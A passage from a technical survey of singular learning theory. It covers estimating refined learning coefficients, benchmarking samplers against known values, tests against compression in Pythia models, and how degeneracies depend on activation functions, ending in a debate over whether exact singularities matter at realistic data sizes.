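A single λ̂ for a whole network does not show which part of it is complex, so researchers also estimate refined LLCs. The weight-refined LLC lets only one component's parameters vary, such as those of one attention head, and holds the rest at their trained values. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code. Ji and colleagues combine the two by varying one component's parameters and measuring the loss on bracket-matching problems. *Interpreting Complexity*, a 2025 forum post, narrows the data to a single input and estimates a coefficient for it.

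Refined coefficients don't add up to the coefficient of the whole. For the loss (u+v)², λ is 1/2. If only u varies, the loss is quadratic in u and the refined value is 1/2, and the same holds for v. The two values sum to 1 because each calculation holds the other parameter fixed, so changes in u and v can't cancel. A component can therefore look tightly constrained even when changes elsewhere in the network could compensate for changes to it.

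Data refinement causes another difficulty. A network trained on all kinds of text is rarely at a minimum of its loss on code alone, but *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that the estimator approximates a true LLC only near a local minimum. Ji and colleagues avoid this problem by using a loss that measures how far the altered model's predictions diverge from the trained model's, rather than from the correct answers. This divergence is zero at w* and can't be negative, so w* is always an exact minimum. The resulting coefficient describes how tightly the data constrain the model's behavior, whether or not that behavior is correct.

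### Tests against known values

Lau and colleagues estimated the learning coefficient of 545 randomly generated deep linear networks with between roughly a thousand and 100 million parameters. The estimates followed the theoretical values across that whole range, including when the researchers first had to find a solution by training.

Hitchcock and Hoogland corrected a flaw in the comparison. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among all perfect solutions, but each estimate was made at one random solution, whose λ could be higher. For the corrected benchmark, they constructed solutions whose λ is known. Some are the most degenerate possible, in networks of up to 100 million parameters. Others are less degenerate, in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because computing the exact λ is too slow for larger ones.

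Hitchcock and Hoogland ran five samplers on the benchmark. Every sampler was right on average at some step size, but for plain SGLD many of the chains diverged at those step sizes. SGLD with RMSProp, which adapts the step in each coordinate to the typical size of the gradient there, performed best overall. It gave accurate estimates over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked pairs of networks correctly. When its step size was too large, the loss spiked and the estimates were far above the theoretical maximum of d/2, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate without these signs.

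Every sampler was biased. Plain SGLD consistently underestimated the learning coefficient at the most degenerate solutions, while RMSProp-SGLD consistently overestimated it at the less degenerate ones. Because a network may become more or less degenerate during training, part of a change in λ̂ could come from a change in the sampler's error.

Existing theory doesn't explain why the samplers work as well as they do. Standard convergence proofs require the gradient to grow no faster than the distance from the minimum. In a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers the gradient grows faster than that. Far enough from the minimum, a step can overshoot to a point where the gradient is even larger, and the chain diverges. The successful chains evidently stay close enough to w* to avoid this, but Hitchcock and Hoogland consider why they do so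 an open problem. They suggest combining adaptive steps with momentum. Another candidate for the benchmark is the microcanonical Langevin sampler that Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) developed for large Bayesian neural networks.

The checks are less direct for nonlinear networks. Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with MALA, which uses the whole dataset at every step and corrects its numerical errors. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons, the two samplers' estimates agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This agreement rules out a large error from minibatches in that network, but both estimates could still differ from the true λ because the samplers used the same tether and temperature.

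Another check uses a symmetry of ReLU networks. Dividing one layer's weights by a constant and multiplying the next layer's by the same constant changes neither the network's function nor the exact λ. Lau and colleagues varied the constant over eight orders of magnitude and found that λ̂ was stable, but only after they adjusted the step sizes by hand to undo the rescaling.

In ResNet18 image classifiers, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower estimated learning coefficient, λ̂, and higher test accuracy. This result fits the idea that λ̂ measures complexity. The comparison depends on using the same sampler settings for every network, and nobody knows the true learning coefficient for any of them.

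### A test against compression

Urdshals and colleagues looked for an independent check on language models. If there is a lot of room around a network's parameters, then rounding them should do little harm, so networks with a low λ should be easier to compress. A heuristic version of the argument compares the volume of one rounding cell with the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the trained loss. It gives the number of bits needed per parameter as

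b ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε),

where d is the number of parameters.

The experiment used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. At each checkpoint, the researchers rounded every parameter to an evenly spaced grid, whose range they chose to do the least damage. They then found the smallest number of grid values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. Within each model, this number rose almost linearly with λ̂. Linear fits to a selected range of checkpoints accounted for at least 98 per cent of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98).

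This is weaker evidence than the R² suggests. Both λ̂ and the required number of grid values rise during training, and Urdshals and colleagues show that plotting the number of grid values against the training step gives much the same curves. Many other quantities that grow steadily during training might fit just as well. Comparing networks at the same stage of training but with different values of λ̂ would be a harder test.

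The formula doesn't explain the size of the effect either. For a λ̂ of 500 in a model with a billion parameters, it gives less than a millionth of a bit per parameter, so the actual grid size must depend almost entirely on constants that the formula leaves out. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of grid values, but the reported fits use the number of grid values.

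Tolerance for other forms of compression was less closely related to λ̂. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, networks with higher λ̂ mostly tolerated less compression, but the trend flattened late in training for the largest model. Adding noise in proportion to each parameter gave the expected pattern, but adding the same amount to every parameter gave no clear pattern. Removing attention heads produced curves too jagged to compare with λ̂. Urdshals and colleagues call estimates in the hundreds unrealistic for networks of this size and recommend comparing λ̂ only within one model, at fixed settings.

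### Negative estimates and noisy losses

An exact λ is never negative, so a negative λ̂ is a clear sign of trouble. It usually means that w* is not a minimum. The draws drift downhill, and their average loss falls below the loss at w*. Cai works out the extreme case of a perfectly linear loss with gradient g, for which

λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

The landscape in this example has no curvature, so the estimate depends only on the slope and the sampler's settings. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, Cai found an average λ̂ of −3,161 after one pass through the data. The average became positive only between the eighth and ninth passes. When estimates go negative, Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger tether, but warn that smaller steps and shorter chains can leave the region underexplored. If the tether is very strong, the draws reflect the tether instead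 of the loss landscape.

The estimate is also sensitive to the measured loss at w*, because the formula multiplies any error in it by nβ. When nβ is 72,000, an error of 0.001 shifts λ̂ by 72. In 2019 Toru Imai proposed estimating λ as (nβ)² times the variance of the loss across the draws. This works because the second derivative of λ log t is −λ/t², and it doesn't require the loss at w* because adding a constant to every loss leaves the variance unchanged.

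With minibatches, however, the variance has two sources. The loss varies between parameter settings, which is the signal, and between batches at the same setting, which is noise. Cai's correction evaluates several fresh batches at each setting, estimates the noise from their spread, and subtracts it. In a test on the quadratic loss u², with λ = 1/2 and artificial noise, the uncorrected variance gave 6.83 and the corrected one 0.58. The correct value for that sampler was 0.55, because its finite step size widens the distribution slightly.

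Correcting for batch noise can reverse the trend in the estimate. Cai trained five networks on handwritten digits and followed them from the 40th to the 100th pass through the data. The uncorrected estimate fell from 801 to 559 on average, while the corrected one rose from 180 to 228. Batch noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected estimate at the 40th pass, and its decline as training continued hid the rise.

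The size of that rise still depended on the tether. With the tether's width at half, one, two and four times the standard value, the average rise was 5.5, 48, 101 and 53, respectively. The correction removes noise from the measured losses but doesn't fix errors in the chain's path, and a slope at w* still inflates the variance. The reversal disappeared when Cai removed the linear part of the loss fluctuations, so it may come more from a changing slope at the checkpoints than from a change in the basin's shape.

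## Which degeneracies depend on the exact activation function?

Most networks with a known λ are linear, and several standard examples of degeneracy, such as the dead neuron, rely on ReLU. Current language models mostly use smooth activation functions such as GELU, or gated ones, where each neuron multiplies two linear functions of its input after passing one through a smooth curve. Some kinds of degeneracy don't depend on the activation function, but others are exact only for ReLU and become approximations with GELU, whose accuracy depends on the data.

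### Freedom under any activation function

Reordering hidden neurons only produces separate copies of a solution, whatever the activation function. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More et al., 2026) notes that a finite set of such symmetries multiplies the posterior weight by a constant and leaves λ unchanged.

A neuron whose output weights are all zero has no effect, so its input weights and bias can take any values. With 512 inputs, that gives 513 free directions. A wide network can therefore represent any narrower one by setting the output weights of its extra neurons to zero.

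Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) describe two further sources of degeneracy in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. One is linear dependence between activations. Suppose the third neuron's output equals the sum of the first two on all the training data. Raising a next-layer neuron's weights on the first two by some amount and lowering its weight on the third by the same amount then leaves its input unchanged on that data. If the next layer has 100 neurons, a single dependence gives 100 free directions.

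The other source is linear dependence between gradients, which measure how the network's output responds to changes in each neuron's input. If some combination of these changes has no first-order effect on the output, the loss has zero curvature along weight changes that produce it, though these weight changes may still raise the loss at higher order. For example, if the output is z² and z is zero on all the data, the gradient is zero, but making z nonzero raises the squared error as z⁴. Linear dependence between activations, by contrast, always gives a direction in weight space along which the loss stays constant.

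Attention also has degeneracies that don't depend on the neurons' activation function. An attention head compares positions using the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so one can multiply the first by any invertible matrix and cancel the change in the second. If each matrix is 512 by 64, the two have 65,536 parameters in total, and 64² = 4,096 directions in parameter space leave the product unchanged. Varadarajan and colleagues prove that λ is half the difference, or 30,720, if the product has full rank and every change in it can be detected from the data. The value and output matrices have the same kind of degeneracy. Bushnaq and colleagues add that two heads with identical attention patterns on the training data can also exchange parts of their value and output matrices, which gives another 8,192 free directions at this head size.

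### Freedom that comes from ReLU

The rescaling symmetry that Lau and colleagues used to check their estimator applies to each ReLU neuron separately, because ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x) for any positive c. It gives every hidden neuron one free direction at every point in parameter space.

A dead neuron's input weights, bias and output weights can all change without affecting the network's output, as long as the neuron stays off. With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, that makes 1,025 free directions, about twice as many as for a neuron that still fires but has zero output weights.

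Bushnaq and colleagues call two neurons synchronised if they fire on exactly the same training inputs. Both neurons are linear when they are on and zero when they are off, so the pair acts as a small linear network that switches on and off as a unit. Multiplying their input weights by an invertible matrix C and their output weights by its inverse therefore leaves the network's outputs on the training inputs unchanged. The entries of C must not be negative, so that the mixed neurons still switch on and off together. A group of s synchronised neurons has s² free directions, provided that their inputs are linearly independent. Three neurons have nine, of which three are the ordinary rescalings. LeakyReLU, which has a gentle slope in place of the flat half, keeps both rescaling and synchronisation but has no dead neurons.

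Bushnaq and colleagues expect exact synchronisation to be rare in real models, so they also consider neurons whose activations differ meaningfully on only a few data points. Mixing these neurons raises the loss slightly.

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which linear mixtures of a layer's neurons can be undone after the activation function, for every input. With no activation function, any invertible mixture works. ReLU allows only reordering and positive rescaling, and the sigmoid allows only reordering. *Relative Representations* (2024) lists GELU among the functions that allow at most reordering and rescaling, but GELU doesn't allow rescaling, because the ratio of GELU(2x) to GELU(x) changes with x, from 2.32 at x = 1 to 2.003 at x = 3.

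Godfrey and colleagues tested the ReLU result on image classifiers. They transformed the weights of one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell much less after random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation, which the later layers could not undo. They also found that in a standard image network, single neurons in a ReLU layer were easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons, but this advantage disappeared in networks without an activation function at that layer.

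### Two neurons and three activation functions

The network f(x) = a₁σ(w₁x) + a₂σ(w₂x), with a ReLU activation σ, outputs (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂)x when all the weights and inputs are positive. The data then constrain only a₁w₁ + a₂w₂, so λ is 1/2, whereas a regular model with four parameters has λ = 2.

If w changes from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1) and a from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5), the sum a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ is still 2, so the ReLU network computes the same function. The table shows how much this change affects the output for each activation function.

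| Input x | ReLU | GELU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.003 | −0.0006 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.000002 | −0.50 |

GELU is nearly linear for large positive inputs, so the ReLU symmetry almost holds at x = 5. Tanh is nearly linear close to zero and levels off for large inputs, so for tanh the symmetry holds best at x = 0.1. If the outputs have noise of variance one, a Bayesian learner with GELU neurons needs about a hundred samples to tell the two settings apart at x = 1, and about 400 billion at x = 5.

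The exact λ doesn't reflect this difference. Suppose the inputs cover an interval of positive numbers, and the correct answers come from the GELU network with w = (1.5, 1) and a = (1, 0.5). All four parameters then matter, so λ is 2, even if the interval lies around x = 5.

At the starting point, where all four weights are 1, λ for GELU is 5/4. The two neurons have identical activations, so raising a₁ and lowering a₂ by the same amount doesn't change the loss, and this direction adds nothing to λ. Their gradients are also identical, so raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount makes the loss grow only as the fourth power of the change, which adds 1/4. The loss grows quadratically in the other two directions, which add 1/2 each. With ReLU, the direction that adds 1/4 here would not change the loss at all.

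One identity of ReLU does hold exactly for GELU: σ(x) − σ(−x) = x. It also holds for swish, another smooth function common in language models. It implies, for example, that

σ(x − 1) + σ(−x − 1) = σ(1 − x) + σ(1 + x) − 2,

so a network can reverse the direction of both neurons and correct the difference with its output bias. This is a jump between separate settings and doesn't affect λ. But the identity also makes the activations of four neurons with input weights 1, −1, 2 and −2 linearly dependent, and that does create free directions.

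### Tanh and polynomial networks

Tanh is symmetric about the origin, so reversing the signs of a tanh neuron's input and output weights together doesn't change the network's output. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025) write in *Learning on a Razor's Edge* that researchers widely believe fully connected networks have only discrete symmetries of this kind, but that earlier proofs covered only tanh and the sigmoid. They extend the result to almost all polynomial activation functions of sufficiently high degree. For almost every function that such a network can compute, only finitely many parameter settings produce it.

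In the two-neuron network, each additional power in the polynomial can add a constraint on the parameters, which raises λ. With σ(x) = x², the output depends only on a₁w₁² + a₂w₂², so λ is 1/2, as with ReLU. With σ(x) = x + x², the data also constrain a₁w₁ + a₂w₂, and λ rises to 1. If w₁ and w₂ differ, a third power raises λ to 3/2 and a fourth raises it to 2, which leaves no free direction. If σ is a single power, the network keeps a rescaling symmetry whatever the exponent, because (cx)ᵏ = cᵏxᵏ.

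Shahverdi and colleagues' proof requires a degree above 10¹⁶ for a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, though they expect this bound to be extremely loose. They also show that the exceptions, functions with infinitely many parameter settings, include those of smaller networks contained in the larger one. The discreteness result therefore doesn't apply to a network that has more neurons than it needs.

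Kurumadani's formula covers some of these exceptions. It uses the powers in the activation function's Taylor series, so we can compare activation functions by changing those powers. The table does this for the earlier network with 128 hidden neurons, with all weights set to zero.

| Activation function | Powers | Bound on λ |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 2 | 0.5 |
| tanh | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 5.65 |
| GELU or swish | 1, 2, 4, 6, … | 5.89 |

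Replacing tanh with GELU hardly changes the bound, but ReLU differs at less special parameter settings. However wide it is, a ReLU network with one input and no biases can only compute functions with one slope for positive inputs and another for negative ones. At a typical parameter setting where the network outputs zero, λ is therefore 1, compared with 64 for tanh.

### When a function determines its parameters

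Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every ReLU architecture with at least two neurons in the input layer and in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable parameters. A parameter setting is identifiable if every other setting that computes the same function differs from it only by reordering and rescaling neurons. An open set has positive volume, so these settings aren't isolated exceptions.

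The proof reconstructs the weights from creases in the function. Each ReLU neuron switches on along a boundary in input space, where the function's slope changes. A crease from the second layer bends where it crosses one from the first layer, so the bends show which neuron comes earlier. The direction of each crease and the change of slope across it determine the weights, up to reordering and rescaling. Grillo and Montúfar construct networks in which every crease visibly crosses those of the adjacent layers and show that small changes to the weights preserve this. They then exclude functions that have a second, exceptional representation, such as one that uses the sign reversal described above.

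The number of independent directions in function space is therefore the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. A network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of twenty neurons and one output has 661 parameters and 40 hidden neurons, so it has 621 independent directions. If the correct function comes from the identifiable set and the inputs cover its creases, λ is 310.5, slightly below half the parameter count (330.5).

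Trained ReLU networks could still be far from regular. "Most" in the title refers to architectures, and Grillo and Montúfar leave open how much of the parameter space is identifiable. They also prove that many of the same architectures have another open set on which the parameters are not identifiable, even though no network with fewer neurons in any layer can compute the same function. This result requires at least two hidden layers, two outputs and four neurons in the last hidden layer. Two of those neurons are on for every input, so together they act as a linear map, and many choices of their input and output weights give the same map. The pair has four free directions, including two rescalings, which matches the count for two synchronised neurons.

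Identifiability also depends on the set of inputs. The neuron ReLU(x + 10) has a crease at x = −10, but if all the data lie between −1 and 1, it equals the straight line x + 10 on that data. A network can therefore be identifiable from its outputs on all inputs and still have many free directions on its training data. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, derive conditions under which a finite set of samples is enough to identify the parameters locally. For networks with one hidden layer, they give necessary and sufficient conditions for a bounded set of inputs.

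Training doesn't pick settings at random either. If fitting the data doesn't require the network's full capacity, low-loss settings lie near those with redundant neurons. The settings with redundant neurons have zero volume in the full parameter space, just as the centre of the cross does, but they can still determine where the posterior concentrates. Identifiability only requires that different settings give different functions, however small the difference. The outputs of the two GELU settings above differ by two millionths at x = 5, which is enough to make the functions distinct but would have no practical effect.

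### The problem of analyticity

Watanabe's theorem requires an analytic loss, which even a single ReLU neuron can fail to give. An example is f(x) = a·ReLU(x − b), with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a target output of zero. For b between 0 and 1, the average squared error is a²(1 − b)³/3. For b above 1, the neuron never fires and the loss is exactly zero. An analytic function that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere, so this loss isn't analytic. The volume of parameter settings with loss below ε doesn't shrink to zero as ε does, so λ is zero for the dead neuron.

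For a finite dataset, the difficulty often disappears locally. If no data point lies on a neuron's switching boundary, small changes to the weights leave every neuron's on-off pattern unchanged, and the squared error is a polynomial in the parameters nearby. Aoyagi used the same idea of splitting the inputs by on-off pattern to derive her values of λ for one hidden layer. The local argument does not cover a boundary crossing a data point, which may happen often during training.

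*Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023) avoids the condition by deriving an upper bound on the free energy directly. The constant that replaces λ in this bound stays bounded even if the network has more layers than it needs, which supports the idea that extra layers add little to the complexity of a ReLU network. But an upper bound can't show which of two solutions the posterior favours, because that depends on their actual free energies.

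Replacing ReLU with a smooth function that approaches it doesn't recover ReLU's learning coefficient λ. The function xΦ(tx), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, is GELU when t = 1 and approaches ReLU as t goes to infinity. For the two neurons with w = (1.5, 1) and a = (1, 0.5), λ is 2 at every finite t but 1/2 for ReLU. As t increases, the extra directions affect the volume only at smaller and smaller loss tolerances.

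### What carries over to language models

GELU and swish are analytic, so language models that use them come closer to the conditions of Watanabe's theorem than ReLU networks do. Silent neurons and dependent activations still allow some weights to change without affecting the model's output. The attention matrices can also change in this way, but many current models encode position by rotating the queries and keys, which allows only transformations of the query and key matrices that are compatible with the rotations. The rotations don't restrict the value and output matrices.

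Gated layers bring back an exact rescaling symmetry. In the common version, a neuron computes swish(g·x)·(u·x), where g and u are weight vectors. Multiplying u by any nonzero number and dividing the neuron's output weights by the same number doesn't change the network's output. Each neuron therefore has one free direction, as in a ReLU network, but here it comes from the multiplication and doesn't depend on the shape of swish. Gated neurons can also mix like synchronised ReLUs if their gate weights g are identical, but the set of parameters where this holds has zero volume. ReLU neurons only need to switch on and off together, which can happen throughout a region of parameter space.

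Exact values of λ for ReLU networks don't carry over to smooth networks, such as those using GELU, and neither do counts of free directions that rely on dead or synchronised neurons. Identifiability theorems for ReLU networks don't apply, because their proofs use creases that smooth networks lack. How well the corresponding approximations hold depends on the inputs that reach each neuron. GELU and ReLU differ by at most 0.17, and by less than 0.005 when the input is more than 3 from zero. One can test an approximate symmetry by applying the transformation to a trained model's weights and measuring how much its predictions change on real data.

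## Do exact singularities matter at realistic data sizes?

The learning coefficient λ describes exact degeneracy, the freedom to change parameters that remains as the permitted increase in loss goes to zero. Effective degeneracy is the freedom to change parameters without raising the loss by more than a stated amount, about 1/n for a learner with n samples. The two can differ greatly. For example, the pair of GELU neurons with inputs around 5 had an almost exact symmetry but no exact freedom.

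Dmitry Vaintrob argues that effective degeneracy is what matters in realistic networks, and that exact singularities explain little of it. He accepts Watanabe's theorems but doubts that any network of interest is trained on enough data for them to apply.

### Small changes destroy a singularity

The loss w⁴ has λ = 1/4. Adding any positive multiple of w², however small, makes the minimum quadratic and raises λ to 1/2. But the extra term only matters when there is enough data to detect it. The table gives the λ̂ that an ideal sampler without a tether would return for w⁴ + 0.001·w².

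| nβ | λ̂ |
|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.27 |
| 10⁶ | 0.37 |
| 10⁸ | 0.49 |

At nβ = 10⁴ the estimate is close to the coefficient of w⁴, a loss that the learner doesn't actually have.

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob argues that real losses contain many such extra terms. For example, a network may approximate a polynomial with sigmoid neurons and never match it exactly. Loss functions with a nontrivial singularity have measure zero among all loss functions, so he expects a generic disturbance to leave a bowl-shaped minimum, apart from small corrections for symmetries built into the architecture. A singular model of the loss can therefore be very accurate and still give the wrong λ.

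Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, make this sensitivity precise by proving that the rank of the Hessian is at most 2λ at any local minimum of an analytic expected loss. The rank is the number of directions with nonzero curvature, even if that curvature is only 10⁻²⁰. A disturbance therefore raises the lower bound on λ by 1/2 for each flat direction it bends slightly upwards.

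Carroll, replying to a critic of the theory, argued that the optimal parameters of nontrivial neural networks are singularities. This is right for the degeneracies that an architecture guarantees, such as the free directions in a product of query and key matrices, which exist whatever the data, but it is less clear for others. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) proves that at every "regular" parameter setting of a tanh network, each way of changing the parameters changes the output to first order. λ can therefore be below half the parameter count only if the optimal settings include non-regular ones, which can happen if, for instance, a smaller tanh network generated the data. Real data are unlikely to satisfy that condition exactly.

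### Widths multiply in high dimension

The remainder in Watanabe's expansion stays bounded for a fixed number of parameters, but the bound can be very large when there are many parameters. Suppose two solutions have the same loss, but the first has a λ that is lower by 10 and the second is twice as wide in each of 1,000 directions. The extra width makes the second solution's volume larger by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which lowers its free energy by 693. The first solution's smaller λ lowers its free energy by 10 log n, so it has the lower free energy overall only when n exceeds 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

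Vaintrob says that, in the worst case, the theory needs a number of samples exponential in some power of the number of parameters. He concedes that this proves little by itself, because many approximations in physics work well before their worst-case guarantees apply. Whether the theory holds at realistic data sizes therefore has to be checked in particular networks.

### A network that learns to output zero

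Vaintrob's *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* works through an example that should favour the theory, since its loss has an exact singularity. It is the tanh network from the shopping problem, with 128 neurons, 256 parameters and no biases:

f(x) = a₁·tanh(w₁x) + … + a₁₂₈·tanh(w₁₂₈x).

The inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the correct output is always zero. Vaintrob took λ to be 64, its value at a typical setting where the output weights a are all zero. He judged that the extra degeneracy where the input weights w are zero too was not strong enough to lower it. (It is, as a reply to the post pointed out, but his argument is easiest to follow with his own figure.)

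To see how much data it takes to reach that limit, he splits the network's output into modes. Any function with a finite average square can be written as

f = c₀h₀ + c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + …,

where hₖ is the Hermite polynomial of degree k. For normally distributed inputs, the product of two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero, and with the right scaling each one's square averages to one. The loss, which is the average of f², is therefore c₀² + c₁² + c₂² + …. Because tanh is an odd function, only the odd modes appear. For the single neuron tanh(x), the first mode alone supplies 93 per cent of the average square.

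The later modes shrink at a rate set by how far from the real line tanh becomes infinite in the complex plane, which is π/2. For input weights of size up to one, cₖ falls roughly as e^(−(π/2)√k), and its square as e^(−π√k). A mode affects the posterior only if n times its contribution to the loss is about one or more, so the learner can't detect mode k until n reaches about e^(π√k). For mode 99, that is about 4 × 10¹³ samples.

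Each detectable mode adds at most about 1/2 to λ̂, the same amount as a curved direction at a bowl-shaped minimum. The number of odd modes gives a rough upper bound on λ̂, up to constant factors.

| n | Detectable odd modes | Rough ceiling on λ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 2 | 1 |
| 10⁶ | 10 | 5 |
| 10⁹ | 22 | 11 |
| 10¹² | 39 | 19.5 |
| 10¹⁵ | 60 | 30 |

By this count, λ̂ can't reach 64 until 128 odd modes are detectable, which takes about 6 × 10²¹ samples. With a million samples, the network behaves like a model with at most ten parameters.

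The ceiling grows as the square of log n. Vaintrob conjectured that λ̂ itself grows at this rate, which would make the free energy grow as the cube of log n. In Watanabe's expansion, it grows linearly in log n. Vaintrob sampled the network over a range of inverse temperatures and found the quadratic growth he expected. He warned that sampling at low temperature is notoriously unreliable and that the measurement could be flawed.

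An ordinary bowl also describes the loss poorly. At the setting where all the weights are zero, the curvature is zero in every direction. At a typical setting with zero output weights, 128 directions have positive curvature, so the Hessian's rank gives a λ of 64. But dozens of those curvatures are below a trillionth. Vaintrob describes the low-loss region as a valley with many finite widths. The directions stop being effectively flat one by one as n grows.

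### The correct limit is much lower

Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, replied that λ for this network is far below 64. The correct value is the 5.65 that Kurumadani's formula gives when all the weights are zero. Vaintrob accepted the correction and added that Watanabe had written to him with the same point.

With the correction, the ceiling passes the limit of 5.65 at about e^(π√23), or 3.5 million, samples, when the twelfth odd mode (k = 23) becomes detectable. The argument still shows that λ̂ is below its limit for smaller samples, but it can't show this for larger ones. The true λ̂ may need many more samples to converge, since the ceiling is only an upper bound, but the example no longer proves that the limit is unreachable at realistic data sizes.

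Vaintrob replied that the basic problem remains, and he is right for much wider networks of this type. With H hidden neurons, the exact λ is about √H/2, and the ceiling reaches that value when n is about e^(4.44·H^(1/4)). For 10,000 neurons, λ is 50 and n has to be at least about 2 × 10¹⁹, again ignoring constant factors. The data required still grows faster than any power of the width, though far more slowly than with the original figure for λ.

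Gerraty broadly accepted this argument but objected to Vaintrob's claim that the conclusion holds for any activation function. The conclusion depends on λ growing with the width. In a two-layer linear network, λ stops depending on the width once the hidden layer is wide enough, and Gerraty noted that Aoyagi's results include ReLU cases where the same happens. In these cases, the amount of data needed may stay constant as the width increases.

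The linear version of the zero-function network approaches the limit quickly. Its output is (a₁w₁ + … + a₁₂₈w₁₂₈)·x, so it has only one mode and λ is 1/2. With a uniform prior between −1 and 1 on each weight, λ̂ is within 1 per cent of 1/2 after ten samples. The tanh network has the same number of parameters, but its modes differ in strength by many orders of magnitude, and each becomes detectable at a different sample size. Vaintrob agreed that linear networks have a much lower λ, and said the same of networks whose activation functions have Taylor series with few terms.

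### A matrix with no gap in its singular values

The spread of strengths is also central to Vaintrob's second example, from *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, in which the learner has to write a fixed matrix M as a product of two trainable matrices. The answer depends on the singular values of M, which measure how strongly M stretches its inputs along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If some singular values are exactly zero, M has less than full rank and λ is lower.

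Vaintrob chose this problem because it resembles low-rank adaptation, in which engineers change a trained model by adding a product of two thin matrices to its weights. He reports that the bulk of the singular values in real weight matrices roughly follows a power law, sᵢ = i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. Most of the values are small but none is zero. One could try to apply singular learning theory by choosing a cutoff and treating all values below it as zero.

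The approximation works only if n is large enough to detect the smallest value kept and too small to detect the largest value dropped. Vaintrob states the first condition as n being much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest value kept. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with α = 0.5 and a cutoff after the hundredth value, n would have to be much larger than 100 and much smaller than 101, so no n works. If the matrix instead had a hundred values of 1 and the rest were 0.0001, any n much larger than 1 and much smaller than 100 million would work.

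Together, the 900 dropped values account for 31 per cent of the matrix's total squared size, though each is less than a tenth of the largest value. Setting them to zero changes the target, and the resulting error adds a term to the free energy that grows in proportion to n.

A different cutoff gives a different λ. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) describes how such coefficients are the sum of 1/2 for each regular direction and the coefficient of a smaller singular problem. For two square factors of size d and a target of rank r, there are r(2d − r) regular directions. The smaller problem is learning a zero matrix of size d − r, for which λ is 3(d − r)²/8 when d − r is even.

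| Values kept, out of 1,000 | Regular part | Singular part | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95,000 | 303,750 | 398,750 |
| 500 | 375,000 | 93,750 | 468,750 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 |

The exact λ is 500,000, because no singular value is zero. As n grows, the learner detects more of the singular values, so no single row describes the free energy over a wide range of n. Vaintrob says that the singular approximation gets even the growth rate wrong, but he omits most of the calculation. He also says that the example might mislead, because the few large singular values outside the power law could matter most, or because factorising a matrix could be a poor model of Bayesian learning in general.

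### What λ̂ still measures

Vaintrob still considers λ̂ a sound measure of effective degeneracy. He objects mainly to calling it a learning coefficient, because the name implies that it measures a property of a singularity. He would prefer the physicists' term, heat capacity. He also agrees that the free energy of a low-loss region governs how well a Bayesian learner generalises, whether or not the region contains a singularity.

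Chen and Murfet (2025), who work within the programme, offer an account of scale in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They split the distribution of text into modes, which are patterns such as one token regularly following another. A pair of tokens that occur only together, once in a million positions, would be a mode of strength 0.001. They prove that if a model's gradients and log-probabilities barely respond to the weak modes, removing those modes from the data barely changes λ̂. The estimate then describes a simplified distribution of text, and nβ controls the resolution. This could also explain why λ̂ is often stable at parameter settings that don't exactly minimise the true loss.

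However, the theorem holds only if the tether strength γ exceeds nβ times the largest curvature anywhere the sampler goes. For a bowl, the earlier formula for λ̂ then gives each direction less than 1/4, compared with its full share of 1/2. At the settings used for Pythia, the condition would require all curvatures to stay below 10. The theorem therefore covers only strongly tethered estimates, which are the furthest from the exact λ.

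Asked about this paper, Vaintrob said he liked it but that it addressed a different issue. Chen and Murfet simplify the data and then study the geometry of the resulting loss. Vaintrob's modes belong to the functions the network can compute, and they cause problems even when the target is as simple as zero.

Murfet claims less for the estimates than Vaintrob's criticism might suggest. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, he said the theory can't guarantee that phase transitions occur even in toy systems, because it leaves the lower-order terms unknown. He thought the absolute values of λ̂ in language models were most likely wrong, and he put more trust in how λ̂ changes during training. Carroll defends small singular models as a starting point for generalising to deeper networks. Vaintrob compares them to the harmonic oscillator, an idealised spring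 that physicists use to understand systems that are not springs.

Muta and Imaizumi offer some theoretical support for λ as a measure of complexity at a finite scale. They count how many reference functions it takes for every loss function near a perfect solution to lie within a distance τ of one of them. For suitable constants C and ρ, the number is at most

(1 + C/(τ − ρ))^(2λ),

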